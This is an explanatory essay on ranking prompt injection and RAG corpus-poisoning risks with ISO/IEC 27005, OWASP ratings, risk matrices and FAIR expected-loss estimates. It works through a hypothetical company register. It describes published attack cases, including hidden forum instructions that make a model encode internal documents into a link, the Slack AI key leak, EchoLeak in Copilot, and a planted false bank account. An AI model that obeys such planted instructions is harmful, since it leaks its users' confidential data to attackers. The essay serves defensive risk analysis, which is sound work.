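# Ranking prompt injection and corpus poisoning in RAG systems with FAIR and ISO/IEC 27005

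## Risk registers, RAG systems and the two attacks

A risk register lists the ways an organisation could come to harm, with estimates of how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Companies rank the entries and spend limited security budgets from the top down. Two well-known methods help with the ranking: ISO/IEC 27005, an international standard on managing information security risks, and FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), which assigns each threat an expected yearly loss. Both are older than the language models that companies now connect to their files.

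A common way to make that connection is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents that the system fetches for each question. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) cites figures of over 50% for enterprise use in 2024, up from 31% a year earlier. Attackers can insert their own instructions into the model's input (prompt injection) or plant documents for the system to retrieve (corpus poisoning). To rank these attacks, a company needs a likelihood and an impact for each. It must first decide what counts as one attack, which is not obvious.

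### What the register is for

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides a template risk register. Each row describes one threat scenario and lists its likelihood, its impact, the two combined (called "exposure"), the planned response and its cost, and the owner responsible for the risk.

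Their sample register ranks five risks by exposure, which is likelihood multiplied by impact. Ransomware that shuts down the financial systems ranks first, with 0.9 for both, and the organisation spends $3.7 million on network segmentation and backups to address it. The theft of a PC from the reception area is nearly as likely, at 0.75, but its impact is only 0.1. Its exposure of 7.5% is the lowest of the five, so the organisation accepts the risk and spends nothing on it.

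Quinn and colleagues list four responses to a risk. A company can accept it, transfer part of the cost to someone else (typically an insurer), mitigate it with security controls, or avoid it altogether. With a RAG system, avoidance might mean keeping inbound email out of the searchable documents, which makes the assistant less useful. A company needs only the order of the rows in its risk register to decide what to fix first, but it also needs the sizes of the risks to decide whether a fix is worth $3.7 million. A method can get the order right and still be badly wrong about the sizes.

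Each estimate also depends on which controls the analyst assumes are in place. Inherent risk is the risk before any controls, and residual risk is what remains after them. Quinn and colleagues mostly use a third measure, current risk, because nearly every organisation already has some controls. The difference between the inherent and residual figures is how much risk a company believes its controls remove, so an error in either figure directly affects the budget. Ward and Harguess score the inherent risk of information disclosure and of poisoning for a company knowledge assistant, propose controls such as input validation, and then score the residual risk. Inherent risk is partly hypothetical here, since a commercial model usually comes with some of its maker's defences built in.

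A row also has to describe something an analyst can estimate. Quinn and colleagues give "I'm worried about floods" as an example of an entry that nobody can analyse. Their corrected version specifies a hurricane, a storm surge, a flooded data centre, damaged file servers and lost revenue. "Prompt injection" on its own has the same problem as the flood entry. To turn it into a scenario, the analyst has to know where in the system the attacker acts.

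### From document to answer

A RAG system works in two phases. The first happens before anyone asks a question. Ingestion software collects material from shared drives, mailboxes, upload portals or websites, extracts the text and cuts it into passages. An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system stores the vectors in an index. The documents it can retrieve make up its corpus.

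In the second phase, the system embeds a question as a vector *q* and compares it with the vector *d* of each stored passage. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them, *q · d* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖), which is close to 1 when the two point the same way. The system keeps the few passages with the highest scores, and often a further model reorders them. The score measures resemblance to the question and does not reflect whether a passage is true or who wrote it, so an attacker who can guess the question can write a passage to match it.

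In the next step, prompt assembly, the system joins the operator's standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the user's question into one text and sends it to the language model. Most of the problems start at this step. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre explains that many of these systems process instructions and data together, so a model may follow instructions in a passage that was meant only as data.

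The model then writes its answer, which does limited harm by itself but can trigger a tool, such as one that sends email or edits a database, or contain a link. If the model writes a confidential figure into the link's address, whoever runs the server receives that figure when the user's browser opens the link. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* places the damage at this last stage, where software or people act on the model's output.

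### Direct injection, indirect injection and corpus poisoning

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types instructions that make the model break its operator's rules. The effects usually stay within that user's own session.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions are in content that the model reads on a user's behalf. *LLM Prompt Injection*, an entry in the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, likewise describes the indirect form as one where the model takes in the malicious prompt from another data source during normal operation. The user has done nothing wrong and may not notice anything odd.

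NVIDIA describes one such attack on a simple RAG application. The attacker discovers that the application collects comments from a public developer forum, and posts a comment containing instructions in characters that human readers cannot see. The ingestion software stores it. When another user later asks about the same topic, the system retrieves the comment along with internal documents. The model follows the hidden instructions and encodes those documents into a web address. The user's browser loads the address, which sends the data to the attacker. This can happen each time a question retrieves the comment, until someone deletes it.

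Some definitions are looser. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from a widely used list of security flaws in language-model applications, covers any prompt that changes a model's behaviour "in unintended ways", and its core definition does not require an attacker. That is reasonable for a developer looking for bugs, but it causes difficulty in a risk register. The likelihood of a row depends on how often somebody attacks, and a count that mixes attacks with accidents does not measure that frequency.

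Corpus poisoning means placing documents in the corpus so that the system retrieves them and answers as the attacker wishes. The planted passage must score high enough to be retrieved, and once in the prompt it must change the answer. Unlike training data poisoning, this attack does not change the model itself. Ward and Harguess put both under "RAG system poisoning", so their poisoning score covers more than the corpus. They also distinguish outsiders, who must first find a way in, such as an upload form, from insiders, who already have access and can skip the reconnaissance. An employee can also poison the corpus unknowingly by uploading a tampered file.

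### An email that fits two definitions

Suppose a stranger emails a company a message containing an instruction to the model, and the company's RAG system indexes it. This is indirect injection, because the model reads the instruction on an employee's behalf. It is also corpus poisoning, because the attacker has placed a document in the corpus to steer answers.

Corpus poisoning and prompt injection overlap because the first is a route into the system and the second is a payload. A poisoned document can carry either an instruction or a false statement, and MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* entry allows for both. A workable way to distinguish them is to ask what the model must do for the attack to succeed. An instruction succeeds when the model obeys text it should only have reported, while a false statement succeeds when the model works as designed and passes on what the document says. Training a model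 to ignore stray instructions therefore helps against injected instructions but does little about false statements. Wording alone may not identify the payload, since "send all payments to the new account" is a command but could also be an ordinary sentence in a supplier's letter. The test still works if one looks at what the model does with the sentence.

Published classifications handle the overlap in different ways. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the catalogue that contains these entries, includes a demonstration against Slack AI, the assistant in a workplace chat service. A researcher posted a message in a public channel that resembled a search for a particular access key and included instructions to the model. Slack AI indexed the message. When the victim asked for the key, the assistant retrieved the message, found the real key in the victim's private channels and displayed a fake "reauthenticate"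 link with the key in its URL. MITRE records two successive steps in this one attack, RAG poisoning when the researcher posted the message and indirect injection when the model followed its instructions.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each attack paper a single label, based on where the attacker first acts. Of the 64 attack papers, 42 are classed as poisoning before retrieval and only one as exploitation of retrieved content, the category for instructions that act after retrieval. But in five of the poisoning papers, the planted text carries commands, jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety rules) or triggers that make the model refuse to answer. Sorting by payload would move those five to the second category and change the counts to 37 and six. Anyone using such counts to judge which threat is more common therefore needs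 to know how the papers were sorted.

The label can also depend on how the assistant accesses the email. If it opened the mailbox through a live tool instead of searching an index, the same email would match MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, a separate technique. A register with one row per label could therefore list the same email two or three times. It is safer to write each row as a scenario with its own attacker, route, payload and loss, and to treat the labels as a convenience.

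### A company assistant and its three rows

A hypothetical mid-sized company uses a RAG assistant to answer staff questions. The corpus contains internal documents, files that suppliers upload through a portal, and inbound email. Employees can write to the internal documents, anyone with a supplier login can add supplier files, and anyone who knows a company email address can add an email. The assistant searches the whole corpus through a single account with broad access, and the model has standing instructions to withhold personnel files and board papers from staff without clearance. The assistant can show links in its answers but has no tools for sending messages or making payments.

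In Row A, an employee uses direct injection to see documents they are not entitled to see. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, describes this as one of the two aims of prompt injection; the other is to run operations the user is not authorised to run. The guidance also warns that internal systems are exposed, as well as public chatbots. Row A is possible only because the company relies on the model to withhold restricted text. If the search skipped files the employee may not open, that text would never reach the prompt, and no injection could extract it.

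In Row B, an inbound email injects instructions that make the system leak data. When an employee asks an ordinary question, the system retrieves the email, and the model writes confidential material into the address of a link. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, closely resembles this scenario. According to the MITRE record, Copilot retrieved a malicious email as context, searched the data the user could reach and sent it out through web requests. The victim did not have to open the email or click anything. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited it outside the research.

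Row C is a false supplier document that changes an answer about payments. Someone with a supplier's login uploads a notice giving a new bank account. A clerk asks the assistant where to send the money, the assistant accurately reports what the notice says, and the company pays a criminal. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes a demonstration in which Copilot gave a user an attacker's bank details instead of a vendor's and cited a legitimate-looking file. The attacker in that demonstration manipulated the prompt, but in row C a false document is enough to cause the same loss.

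| Row | Attacker | Route | Payload | Loss | Owner | Response under consideration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Member of staff | Chat box | Instruction | Restricted documents seen | Head of information governance | Limit each search to files the user may open |
| B | Outsider | Inbound email in the corpus | Instruction | Confidential data leaked | Head of IT security | Remove links to outside addresses from answers |
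| C | Holder of a supplier login | Supplier upload in the corpus | False statement | Payment to a criminal | Finance director | Confirm new bank details by telephone |

Even with the likelihood and impact columns still empty, the responses show why each row should include the payload. Rows B and C both enter through the corpus, but a scanner that looks for hidden instructions might stop the email and let the supplier's notice through, since the notice contains none. Xu and colleagues note more generally that injection detection does not by itself prevent corpus poisoning. The telephone call in row C would catch a false bank account wherever the clerk had found it, but would do nothing for rows A and B.

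## How ISO/IEC 27005 and risk matrices rank threats

The three rows of the company's register still lack a likelihood and an impact. ISO/IEC 27005 gives a procedure for estimating them but no formula for turning them into a ranking. Many companies use a risk matrix for that, a small table that converts a likelihood rating and an impact rating into a priority.

### The ISO/IEC 27005 process

ISO/IEC 27005 is guidance, as its title and scope state (ISO, 2022). It helps organisations meet the requirements of ISO/IEC 27001, the main standard for managing information security. The techniques in its annex are only examples. The current edition is the fourth, from October 2022. ISO registered a proposal for a new project on 9 July 2026, the first step towards a possible fifth edition.

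The process starts with context, where the company works out whose requirements it has to meet, how it will measure risks and how much risk it is willing to accept. It makes sense to set the limit on acceptable risk before scoring the risks, because people who already know the scores can move the limit to suit the budget.

The next step is identification, which can start from events or from assets. PECB, a certification body, explains that the event-based approach suits a broad view of the threat landscape, while the asset-based approach involves examining assets, threats and vulnerabilities in detail. For the company's assistant, an event-based analyst might start with a payment to a criminal and work back through how a clerk could come to trust a false account number. An asset-based analyst might start with the corpus and ask who can write to it. This leads quickly to the supplier portal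 and the mailbox, but the analyst could easily miss that a clerk can also get a false account number from an ordinary email, without the assistant.

In the analysis step, the company assesses the consequences and likelihood of each scenario to determine its level of risk. ISO defines this level as a "combination" of the two and does not require analysts to multiply them. It defines likelihood as the "chance of something happening", which analysts can express in words, as a probability or as a frequency. According to PECB, the 2022 edition added a semiquantitative technique (numbers attached to rated levels) to the qualitative and quantitative ones. In *Compendium of Risk Management Frameworks with Potential Interoperability*, written for the EU's cybersecurity agency, Lambrinoudakis, Gritzalis and colleagues (2022) found that the previous edition did not set a single method of calculation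 either, though it offered example scales and matrices.

The company then evaluates the results by comparing each level of risk with its criteria and ranking the risks for treatment. The treatment options include the four responses in the previous section, and the risk owners approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. ISO notes that a treatment can create new risks or change existing ones. A company that adds a control to its assistant should therefore rescore every row the control affects.

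Two companies could follow all of this and still rank rows A, B and C in opposite orders if one used a coloured table and the other used FAIR's expected yearly losses. Whether ISO/IEC 27005 can rank prompt injection against corpus poisoning therefore depends on the method a company chooses for the analysis step.

### OWASP's averages and table

OWASP publishes a general risk rating method, which several of the published ratings for language models and RAG systems use. The analyst scores eight likelihood factors from 0 to 9 and averages them. Four factors cover the attackers' skill, their motive, the access they need and the size of their group. The other four cover how easy the weakness is to discover, how easy it is to exploit, how widely known it is and how likely the company is to detect an attack.

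Impact works in a similar way, with four technical factors and four business factors. OWASP advises analysts to use the business factors where they have good information about them. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to below 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. OWASP introduces the method with the formula "Risk = Likelihood * Impact", but the analyst does not actually multiply anything and instead looks up the severity in a matrix:

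| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High impact** | Medium | High | Critical |
| **Medium impact** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low impact** | Note | Low | Medium |

The company's analyst might score the three rows as follows. All the scores are OWASP options except the 0 for privacy in row C, which is there because a false bank account exposes no personal data.

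| Factor | Row A: employee, chat box | Row B: outsider, email | Row C: supplier, false document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill level | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Motive | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Opportunity | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Size of group | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Ease of discovery | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Ease of exploit | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Awareness | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Intrusion detection | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Average likelihood** | **5.625 (medium)** | **7.0 (high)** | **5.375 (medium)** |
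| Financial damage | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reputation damage | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Non-compliance | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Privacy violation | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Average business impact** | **3.5 (medium)** | **4.5 (medium)** | **1.5 (low)** |
| **Severity** | **Medium** | **High** | **Low** |

The resulting ranking puts the email attack first, the curious employee second and the false supplier document last, but averaging the factors can rank an impossible attack above a possible one. Suppose the company stops indexing inbound email, so that row B can no longer happen. The analyst lowers opportunity to 0 and both ease factors to 1, the lowest options. The attackers are as skilled, motivated and numerous as before, so the average likelihood falls only to 5.375. Row B is still a medium risk and still outranks row C. An attack needs both a willing attacker and a way in, but averaging lets a high score for one offset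 a low score for the other.

Averaging also dilutes row C's impact, because the harm in a payment fraud is almost entirely financial and the other three factors are nearly irrelevant. Even if the fraud bankrupted the company, which scores 9 for financial damage, row C's impact would be only 3.0, the bottom of the medium band. Row B scores higher because it does several kinds of harm, though none is catastrophic. OWASP allows analysts to weight the factors or estimate the impact directly, and a sensible analyst would do so here, but the ranking would then depend more on the analyst's judgment than on the method.

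The ranking also depends on the skill factor, which OWASP scores from 1 for attackers with no technical skills to 9 for those with "security penetration skills". OWASP's page opens with a disclaimer about years of debate over this weighting. The published scale makes sense if skilled attackers succeed more often. It makes less sense for an attack that anyone can carry out in plain English, because the lack of a skill requirement is a reason to expect more such attacks. If the analyst reverses the scale, so that 1 becomes 9 and 6 becomes 4, all three rows have a high likelihood and row A ties with row B at High.

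OWASP suggests tuning the scores by comparing the results with a team of experts' ratings. This would catch the absurd result for row B. For a new kind of attack, though, the experts may have little more evidence than the analyst, and their agreement does not show that the ratings match actual losses.

### Published ratings for RAG systems

The company can start from the small risk register that Ward and Harguess published for a RAG system much like its own. They used OWASP's factors but multiplied likelihood by impact. Their labels match OWASP's table.

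| Threat | Before controls: likelihood × impact | After controls: likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6.5 × 3 = 19.5 (High) | 4.63 × 2.25 = 10.41 (Low) |
| RAG system poisoning | 6.63 × 3 = 19.88 (High) | 4.63 × 1.5 = 6.94 (Low) |

Before controls, poisoning ranks first by 0.38. The average of eight whole-number scores is always a multiple of 1/8, and the published likelihoods fit this pattern: 6.5 is 52/8, 6.63 is 53/8 rounded, and 4.63 is 37/8 rounded. If Ward and Harguess averaged the eight factors as OWASP does, the two threats differ by only one point on one factor. On OWASP's skill scale, one point separates an "advanced computer user" (5) from someone with "network and programming skills" (6). Two careful analysts could easily disagree about that, so the order before controls carries almost no information.

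The High labels are just as sensitive to small scoring changes. An impact of 3 is the lowest that OWASP counts as medium, so one point less on a single impact factor would have made the impact low and the severity Medium.

After controls, the order reverses, and disclosure scores well above poisoning. The two likelihoods are now equal, so the gap comes entirely from the impact scores. Ward and Harguess explain which factors each control should lower. For example, checking inputs should make an exploit harder, and vetting documents before they enter the corpus should give attackers fewer opportunities. If the totals were read as amounts of risk, the controls would remove 47% of the disclosure risk and 65% of the poisoning risk, which might persuade a company to pay for them.

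But these scores are the researchers' own reassessment, not test results. Ward and Harguess leave red-teaming (attacking the system to see what gets through) and live testing to future work. ISO notes in its definition of a control that controls may not always have the intended effect, and nobody has checked whether these do. One score also appears to move in the wrong direction. Ward and Harguess say adversarial training raises the skill an attacker needs from "some technical skills" to "security penetration skills". On OWASP's published scale, that change raises the score from 3 to 9 and adds 0.75 to the average likelihood. Presumably they scored this factor in reverse.

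In any case, the company could not copy these numbers into its register, because they are too broad. The disclosure score covers both direct and indirect injection, so rows A and B would share one likelihood even though one attacker is an employee and the other could be anyone on the internet. The poisoning score also covers training data.

*Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) does not use scores. It lists eleven risks and thirteen mitigations and puts a cross wherever a mitigation helps against a risk. A company finds out which risks apply by answering questions about whether its system is public or internal, who hosts it, where the documents come from and who can change them. For example, if only trusted administrators can change the documents, the risk of "knowledge corruption", which is close to corpus poisoning, is removed from the list. The assistant in the example accepts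 supplier uploads and inbound email, so knowledge corruption and indirect prompt injection both stay on the list.

This is a good way to identify risks, but it does not rank them. Retrieval data leakage, the entry closest to row A, has eleven crosses and indirect injection has seven, but the crosses only count the mitigations that apply to each. They also do not distinguish row B from row C, because knowledge corruption and indirect prompt injection have the same seven mitigations, even though the two rows need different controls. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) presents a later catalogue with a similar purpose. It uses the terminology of ISO/IEC 27005 and links 38 attacks to 41 risks and 72 mitigations. Its accompanying tool filters the risks by six properties of the deployment, which would give the company a shorter and more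 relevant list, but the company would still have to rank the risks on it.

Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues (2024) applied OWASP's method to language models before Ward and Harguess did. *Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* uses it on a hypothetical system and maps the threats separately for developers who fine-tune a model, developers who build applications on someone else's model, and end users. Its poisoning entry covers only training data, so it would not help the company score row C.

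The most systematic test of these scoring methods on language models is *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024), which applied OWASP's method and three others to 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types. Three language models scored the attacks, and the researchers reviewed their reasoning and averaged the results. The scores varied little. Under CVSS, a common system for scoring software flaws, 55 of the 56 attacks received the same value for the route of attack. Within most types of attack, the scores on many of OWASP's likelihood factors differed by less than 10% of their average.

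Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing methods distinguish poorly between attacks on language models. I put less weight on this result than they do, for two reasons.

The models scored each attack without details of a specific company, its data or its users, which would distinguish one entry in a risk register from another. The models also tended to repeat scores. GPT-4o gave two attacks identical scores until the researchers asked it for distinct ones. Some of the similarity between scores may therefore come from the models and not from OWASP's factors.

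### Ties, reversals and undefined products

A more basic objection is that the ratings don't support the arithmetic. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that ratings such as low, medium and high form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances. Places in a race, for example, show who finished ahead but not by how many seconds. Adding ratings requires equal steps between them, and multiplying them also requires a true zero. Ward and Harguess's products and OWASP's averages don't meet these requirements.

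The choice of numbers can therefore decide the ranking. Krisper lists several ways people number a five-level scale, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. With the first numbering, a risk with very low likelihood and very high impact scores 1 × 5 = 5, and a risk with low likelihood and medium impact scores 2 × 3 = 6, so the second risk ranks higher. With the other numbering, the same two risks score 1 × 16 = 16 and 2 × 4 = 8, so the first risk ranks higher.

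An analyst can combine ratings without arithmetic. *MATRA* (2026), a method for rating threats to AI agents, breaks an attack into objectives that must all succeed. The analyst rates each objective by its most likely route, then rates the whole attack by its least likely objective. This is sound on an ordinal scale because picking the highest or lowest rating requires only that the ratings have an order. But it can overstate the likelihood of attacks with many steps. In row B, the system has to retrieve the email, the model has to follow its instructions and the browser has to send the data. If each step worked half the time once the attack had reached it, the whole attack would work one time in eight, but the method would give it the same rating as a single step.

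Even with perfect knowledge of the frequencies and costs, a matrix loses information when it sorts them into bands. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, set out the mathematical problems. Suppose a company uses OWASP's severity table and defines medium likelihood as at least once but fewer than ten times a year, and medium impact as at least $10,000 but less than $100,000. Four invented losses would come out like this:

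| Times a year | Cost each time | Average cost per year | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $12,000 | $24,000 | Medium |
| 9 | $90,000 | $810,000 | Medium |
| 12 | $12,000 | $144,000 | High |
| 0.5 | $5,000,000 | $2,500,000 | Medium |

The matrix gives the $24,000 and $810,000 losses the same rating, although one is more than thirty times the other. Cox calls this range compression. The matrix also ranks the $144,000 loss above both the $810,000 and $2.5 million losses, so a company that followed the ranking would address the smallest of the three first. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%.

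Official matrices have the same problem. Krisper retells an example of Cox's that uses a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the small leak's severity is rated negligible, so it gets a medium score while the large one gets a high score. Over a week, the small leak spills 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the large one.

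A risk matrix performs worst when frequent losses are small and rare losses are large. Suppose each risk's likelihood and impact, both measured from 0 to 1, add up to 0.75, and the matrix divides both scales at 0.5. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and impact 0.35 falls in the lowest cell because both values are below 0.5, while a risk with likelihood 0.7 and impact 0.05 falls in a higher cell. But likelihood times impact is 0.14 for the first risk and only 0.035 for the second. Every risk in the lowest cell has a product above 0.125, and every risk in the higher cells has a product of 0.125 or less, so the matrix ranks them worse than a coin toss would.

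Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper, notes that this pattern is quite common in practice. A risk register for a RAG system could well have it too, if employees often try to persuade the assistant to show them a restricted file while outsiders rarely extract confidential data in bulk.

### The matrix as a first sort

Defenders of the matrix can reply that nobody should expect it to rank threats of similar risk. It is a quick way to sort a long list, and it gets the people who run a system to talk about how someone might attack it. OWASP accepts an informal review in many settings, and notes that working through the factors may show testers that their first impression was wrong. To score row B, someone has to ask who can get an email into the corpus and whether anyone reads the logs, which is useful even if the resulting score of 7.0 is not.

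This more modest use has some mathematical support. With the bands in the last example, every risk in a High cell costs at least $100,000 a year on average, and every risk in a Low cell costs less than that. The matrix therefore separates High from Low reliably if the analyst puts each risk in the right band. It is least reliable for Medium, which can include risks of almost any size, even a rare loss of $5 million. Cox proposed a minimum standard of this kind, called weak consistency, which requires every risk in the top category to be larger than every risk in the bottom one. The guarantee depends on bands with real units, such as dollars and times per year, so it does not extend to OWASP's averaged scores, which have no units.

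It is also hard to demonstrate that risk matrices improve discussion. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. Ammann and colleagues' questions about hosting and document sources would prompt much the same discussion without producing a score that someone might later mistake for a measurement.

Critics of risk matrices disagree about whether to keep using them. Cox recommends using them with caution and explaining the judgements built into them. Krisper would drop them and have analysts estimate ranges for frequency and cost, then simulate the total loss. He accepts that a numerical method can also leave out an important factor. For a company that has never listed the threats to its assistant, spending an afternoon on a matrix is probably still worthwhile if someone rechecks everything rated Medium.

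A matrix is much less useful for budgeting. OWASP's advice on deciding what to fix includes an example in which controls costing $100,000 would prevent $2,000 of fraud a year, and so take 50 years to pay for themselves. That comparison requires a yearly loss in dollars, which an analyst cannot get from scores between 0 and 9.

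## How FAIR ranks threats by expected loss

An analyst using FAIR estimates how often a loss will happen each year and how much each loss will cost, then multiplies the two to get a yearly loss in dollars. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) is a short standard that defines the method's factors. *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, from The Open Group, a technology standards consortium, covers the same factors in more detail under the name Open FAIR. Both define risk as the "probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss".

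### How often a loss happens

Threat event frequency is the number of times a year someone attempts the attack described in a row. Susceptibility is the probability that an attempt causes a loss. Multiplying them gives the loss event frequency. If the company's assistant faces 12 malicious emails a year (row B) and each has a 0.05 chance of causing a leak, the company can expect 0.6 leaks a year, or three every five years. Open FAIR usually calls susceptibility "vulnerability", which can confuse security staff, who normally use that word for a software flaw.

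An analyst can split threat event frequency into contact frequency, which is how often an attacker is in a position to act against the system, and probability of action, which is the chance that they then do so. If employees open the assistant 100,000 times a year and try to see a restricted file in one session out of 2,000, row A has 50 attacks a year. The split is less useful for row B. The FAIR Institute counts a criminal as in contact with a web application if they know about it and can reach it over the network. By that test, anyone who knows about the assistant and has a company email address is in contact all the time.

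For a human attacker, the probability of action depends on how they judge the target's value, the effort needed and the chance of being caught. The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1*, the companion standard on carrying out an analysis, notes that a control can deter only attackers who know about it. A dishonest supplier might not upload a false notice after learning that the company confirms new bank details by telephone. If the supplier doesn't know, the call can still stop the payment, but it lowers susceptibility instead of the number of attempts.

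Unusually, Open FAIR also treats a successful attack as a threat event until somebody detects it, and only then as a loss event. This affects row A, because an employee who reads a restricted file may never tell anyone. If five attempts a year succeed and the company notices one, the loss event frequency is one a year. Better logging would then make the risk appear to rise. The figures below avoid this by counting every successful attack, so the mean losses include attacks that cost nothing.

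### Comparing attackers with controls

With records of past attacks, an analyst can estimate susceptibility by dividing the number of losses by the number of attacks. Without such records, the analyst can compare threat capability (the attackers' skill and resources) with resistance strength (the level of attacker capability the controls can stop). The analyst expresses both as percentiles of the attacker population, so a control at the 80th percentile should stop the weakest 80% of attackers.

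Suppose the attackers in one scenario fall between the 60th and 95th percentiles, with every value in between equally likely. The analyst is unsure how strong the control is and puts it anywhere from the 70th to the 90th percentile, again with equal chances. The attackers' range is 35 points wide:

- Attackers in the 10 points below 70 always fail.
- Attackers in the 5 points above 90 always succeed.
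- In the 20 points between, attacker and control are equally likely to be stronger, so half of the attacks succeed. That is equivalent to 10 points of certain success.

Susceptibility is therefore (5 + 10)/35, or about 0.43. If the analyst moved the control's range up to 80–95, susceptibility would halve to about 0.21. Nobody can measure these percentiles directly, so two analysts could easily differ by that much.

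The Open Group acknowledges the problem by comparing security controls to rope. Engineers can state a rope's strength in pounds per square inch, but security controls have no scale as well defined. A rope's tensile strength also doesn't measure how well it would survive a fire. Likewise, a strong scanner for hidden instructions has no strength against row C's false bank account, so rows B and C need separate estimates.

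O-RA advises analysts to estimate factors as high in the model as their data allow, and to break them into sub-factors only if doing so gives a more useful answer. This is sensible for a new kind of attack, because an analyst who has no idea how often injected emails succeed is unlikely to know the attackers' capability percentiles either.

### What a loss costs

Loss magnitude has two parts. Primary loss comes directly from the event, such as the cost of investigating a leak. Secondary loss comes from other people's reactions, such as a regulator's fine or customers leaving. Secondary loss doesn't follow every event, so FAIR gives it a separate probability, confusingly called the secondary loss event frequency.

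In row B, each leak might cost $100,000 to investigate and contain, and half of the leaks might also lead to claims and lost business costing a further $600,000. The mean loss per leak is then $100,000 + 0.5 × $600,000 = $400,000. Simply adding the primary and secondary amounts would give $700,000, which is the loss from a leak that causes both, not the average loss.

Both standards sort costs into six forms: lost productivity, response, replacement, fines and judgments, reputation, and competitive advantage. The Open Group puts money lost to fraud under replacement, so most of row C belongs there. It also notes that malicious insiders have not typically caused large regulatory or reputational losses, because people recognise that trusted staff are hard to guard against. This is one reason to give row A a much lower cost than row B, though an employee who published the board papers could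 still do serious damage.

### The three rows in dollars

The company's analyst starts with these invented estimates:

| Row | Attacks a year | Susceptibility | Mean loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: employee sees restricted documents | 50 | 0.10 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| B: email makes the assistant leak data | 12 | 0.05 | $400,000 | $240,000 |
| C: false supplier document redirects a payment | 2 | 0.30 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
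| **Total** | | | | **$320,000** |

The order is B, A, C, the same as under OWASP's scoring, but the table also shows how far apart the threats are. Row B's expected loss is almost five times row A's and eight times row C's. Rows B and C both produce 0.6 losses a year, so they differ only in the cost of each loss. Row A has by far the most attacks and the most losses, at five a year, but each loss costs little.

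Analysts can also use these numbers for budgeting. Suppose removing links to outside addresses cut row B's susceptibility from 0.05 to 0.01. Its expected annual loss would fall to $48,000, so the control would be worth up to $192,000 a year. Row A would then narrowly become the largest risk.

Multiplication also corrects the ranking of the impossible attack, which OWASP's averages placed above a possible one. If the company stops indexing inbound email, row B's attackers can't reach the assistant that way. The attack's frequency is then zero, so its expected loss is zero too, however skilled and motivated the attackers are.

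### Monte Carlo simulation and the loss exceedance curve

An expected loss is an average, and the actual loss in most years will differ from it. FAIR analysts therefore usually enter a range for each factor instead of a single number. Under O-RA, the analyst estimates a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, and should be 90% confident that the true value falls within the range.

To check whether an analyst is 90% confident in a range, O-RA uses an exercise from Douglas Hubbard, who wrote a book on measuring uncertain quantities. The analyst imagines choosing between two bets. One pays $1,000 if the true value falls within the range, and the other gives a 90% chance of winning $1,000 on the spin of a wheel. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% confident and should widen the range.

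A Monte Carlo simulation then runs the year thousands of times. In each run, it picks a value for each factor, giving more weight to the values the analyst thinks more likely. It uses these values to generate how many losses occur, picks a cost for each loss and adds up the costs. Together, the runs show how often totals of different sizes occur.

Analysts often present the result as a loss exceedance curve, which gives the probability that a year's losses will be higher than each amount. The company's baseline is simple enough to calculate without a simulation, if every loss costs exactly its row's mean, losses arrive at random at a steady average rate (a Poisson distribution) and the three rows are independent:

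| Amount | Chance that the year's losses exceed it |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 59% |
| $320,000 | 45% |
| $500,000 | 21% |
| $1,000,000 | 2% |

The company would almost never lose close to the expected $320,000. In 55% of years no email attack succeeds, and rows A and C together cost about $80,000 on average. One successful email attack raises the total to at least $400,000.

The shape of the curve also depends on how much individual losses vary. The Open Group describes most information security losses as small, with a remote chance of a very large one, and O-RA suggests a log-normal distribution for such losses. Suppose row B's losses follow a log-normal distribution with a median of $150,000 and a mean of $400,000. Row B's expected annual loss is still $240,000, but a single leak costing over $1 million now happens in about 5% of years, which would be impossible if every leak cost exactly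 $400,000. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the difference matters to a finance director buying insurance.

### "Independently identically distributed"

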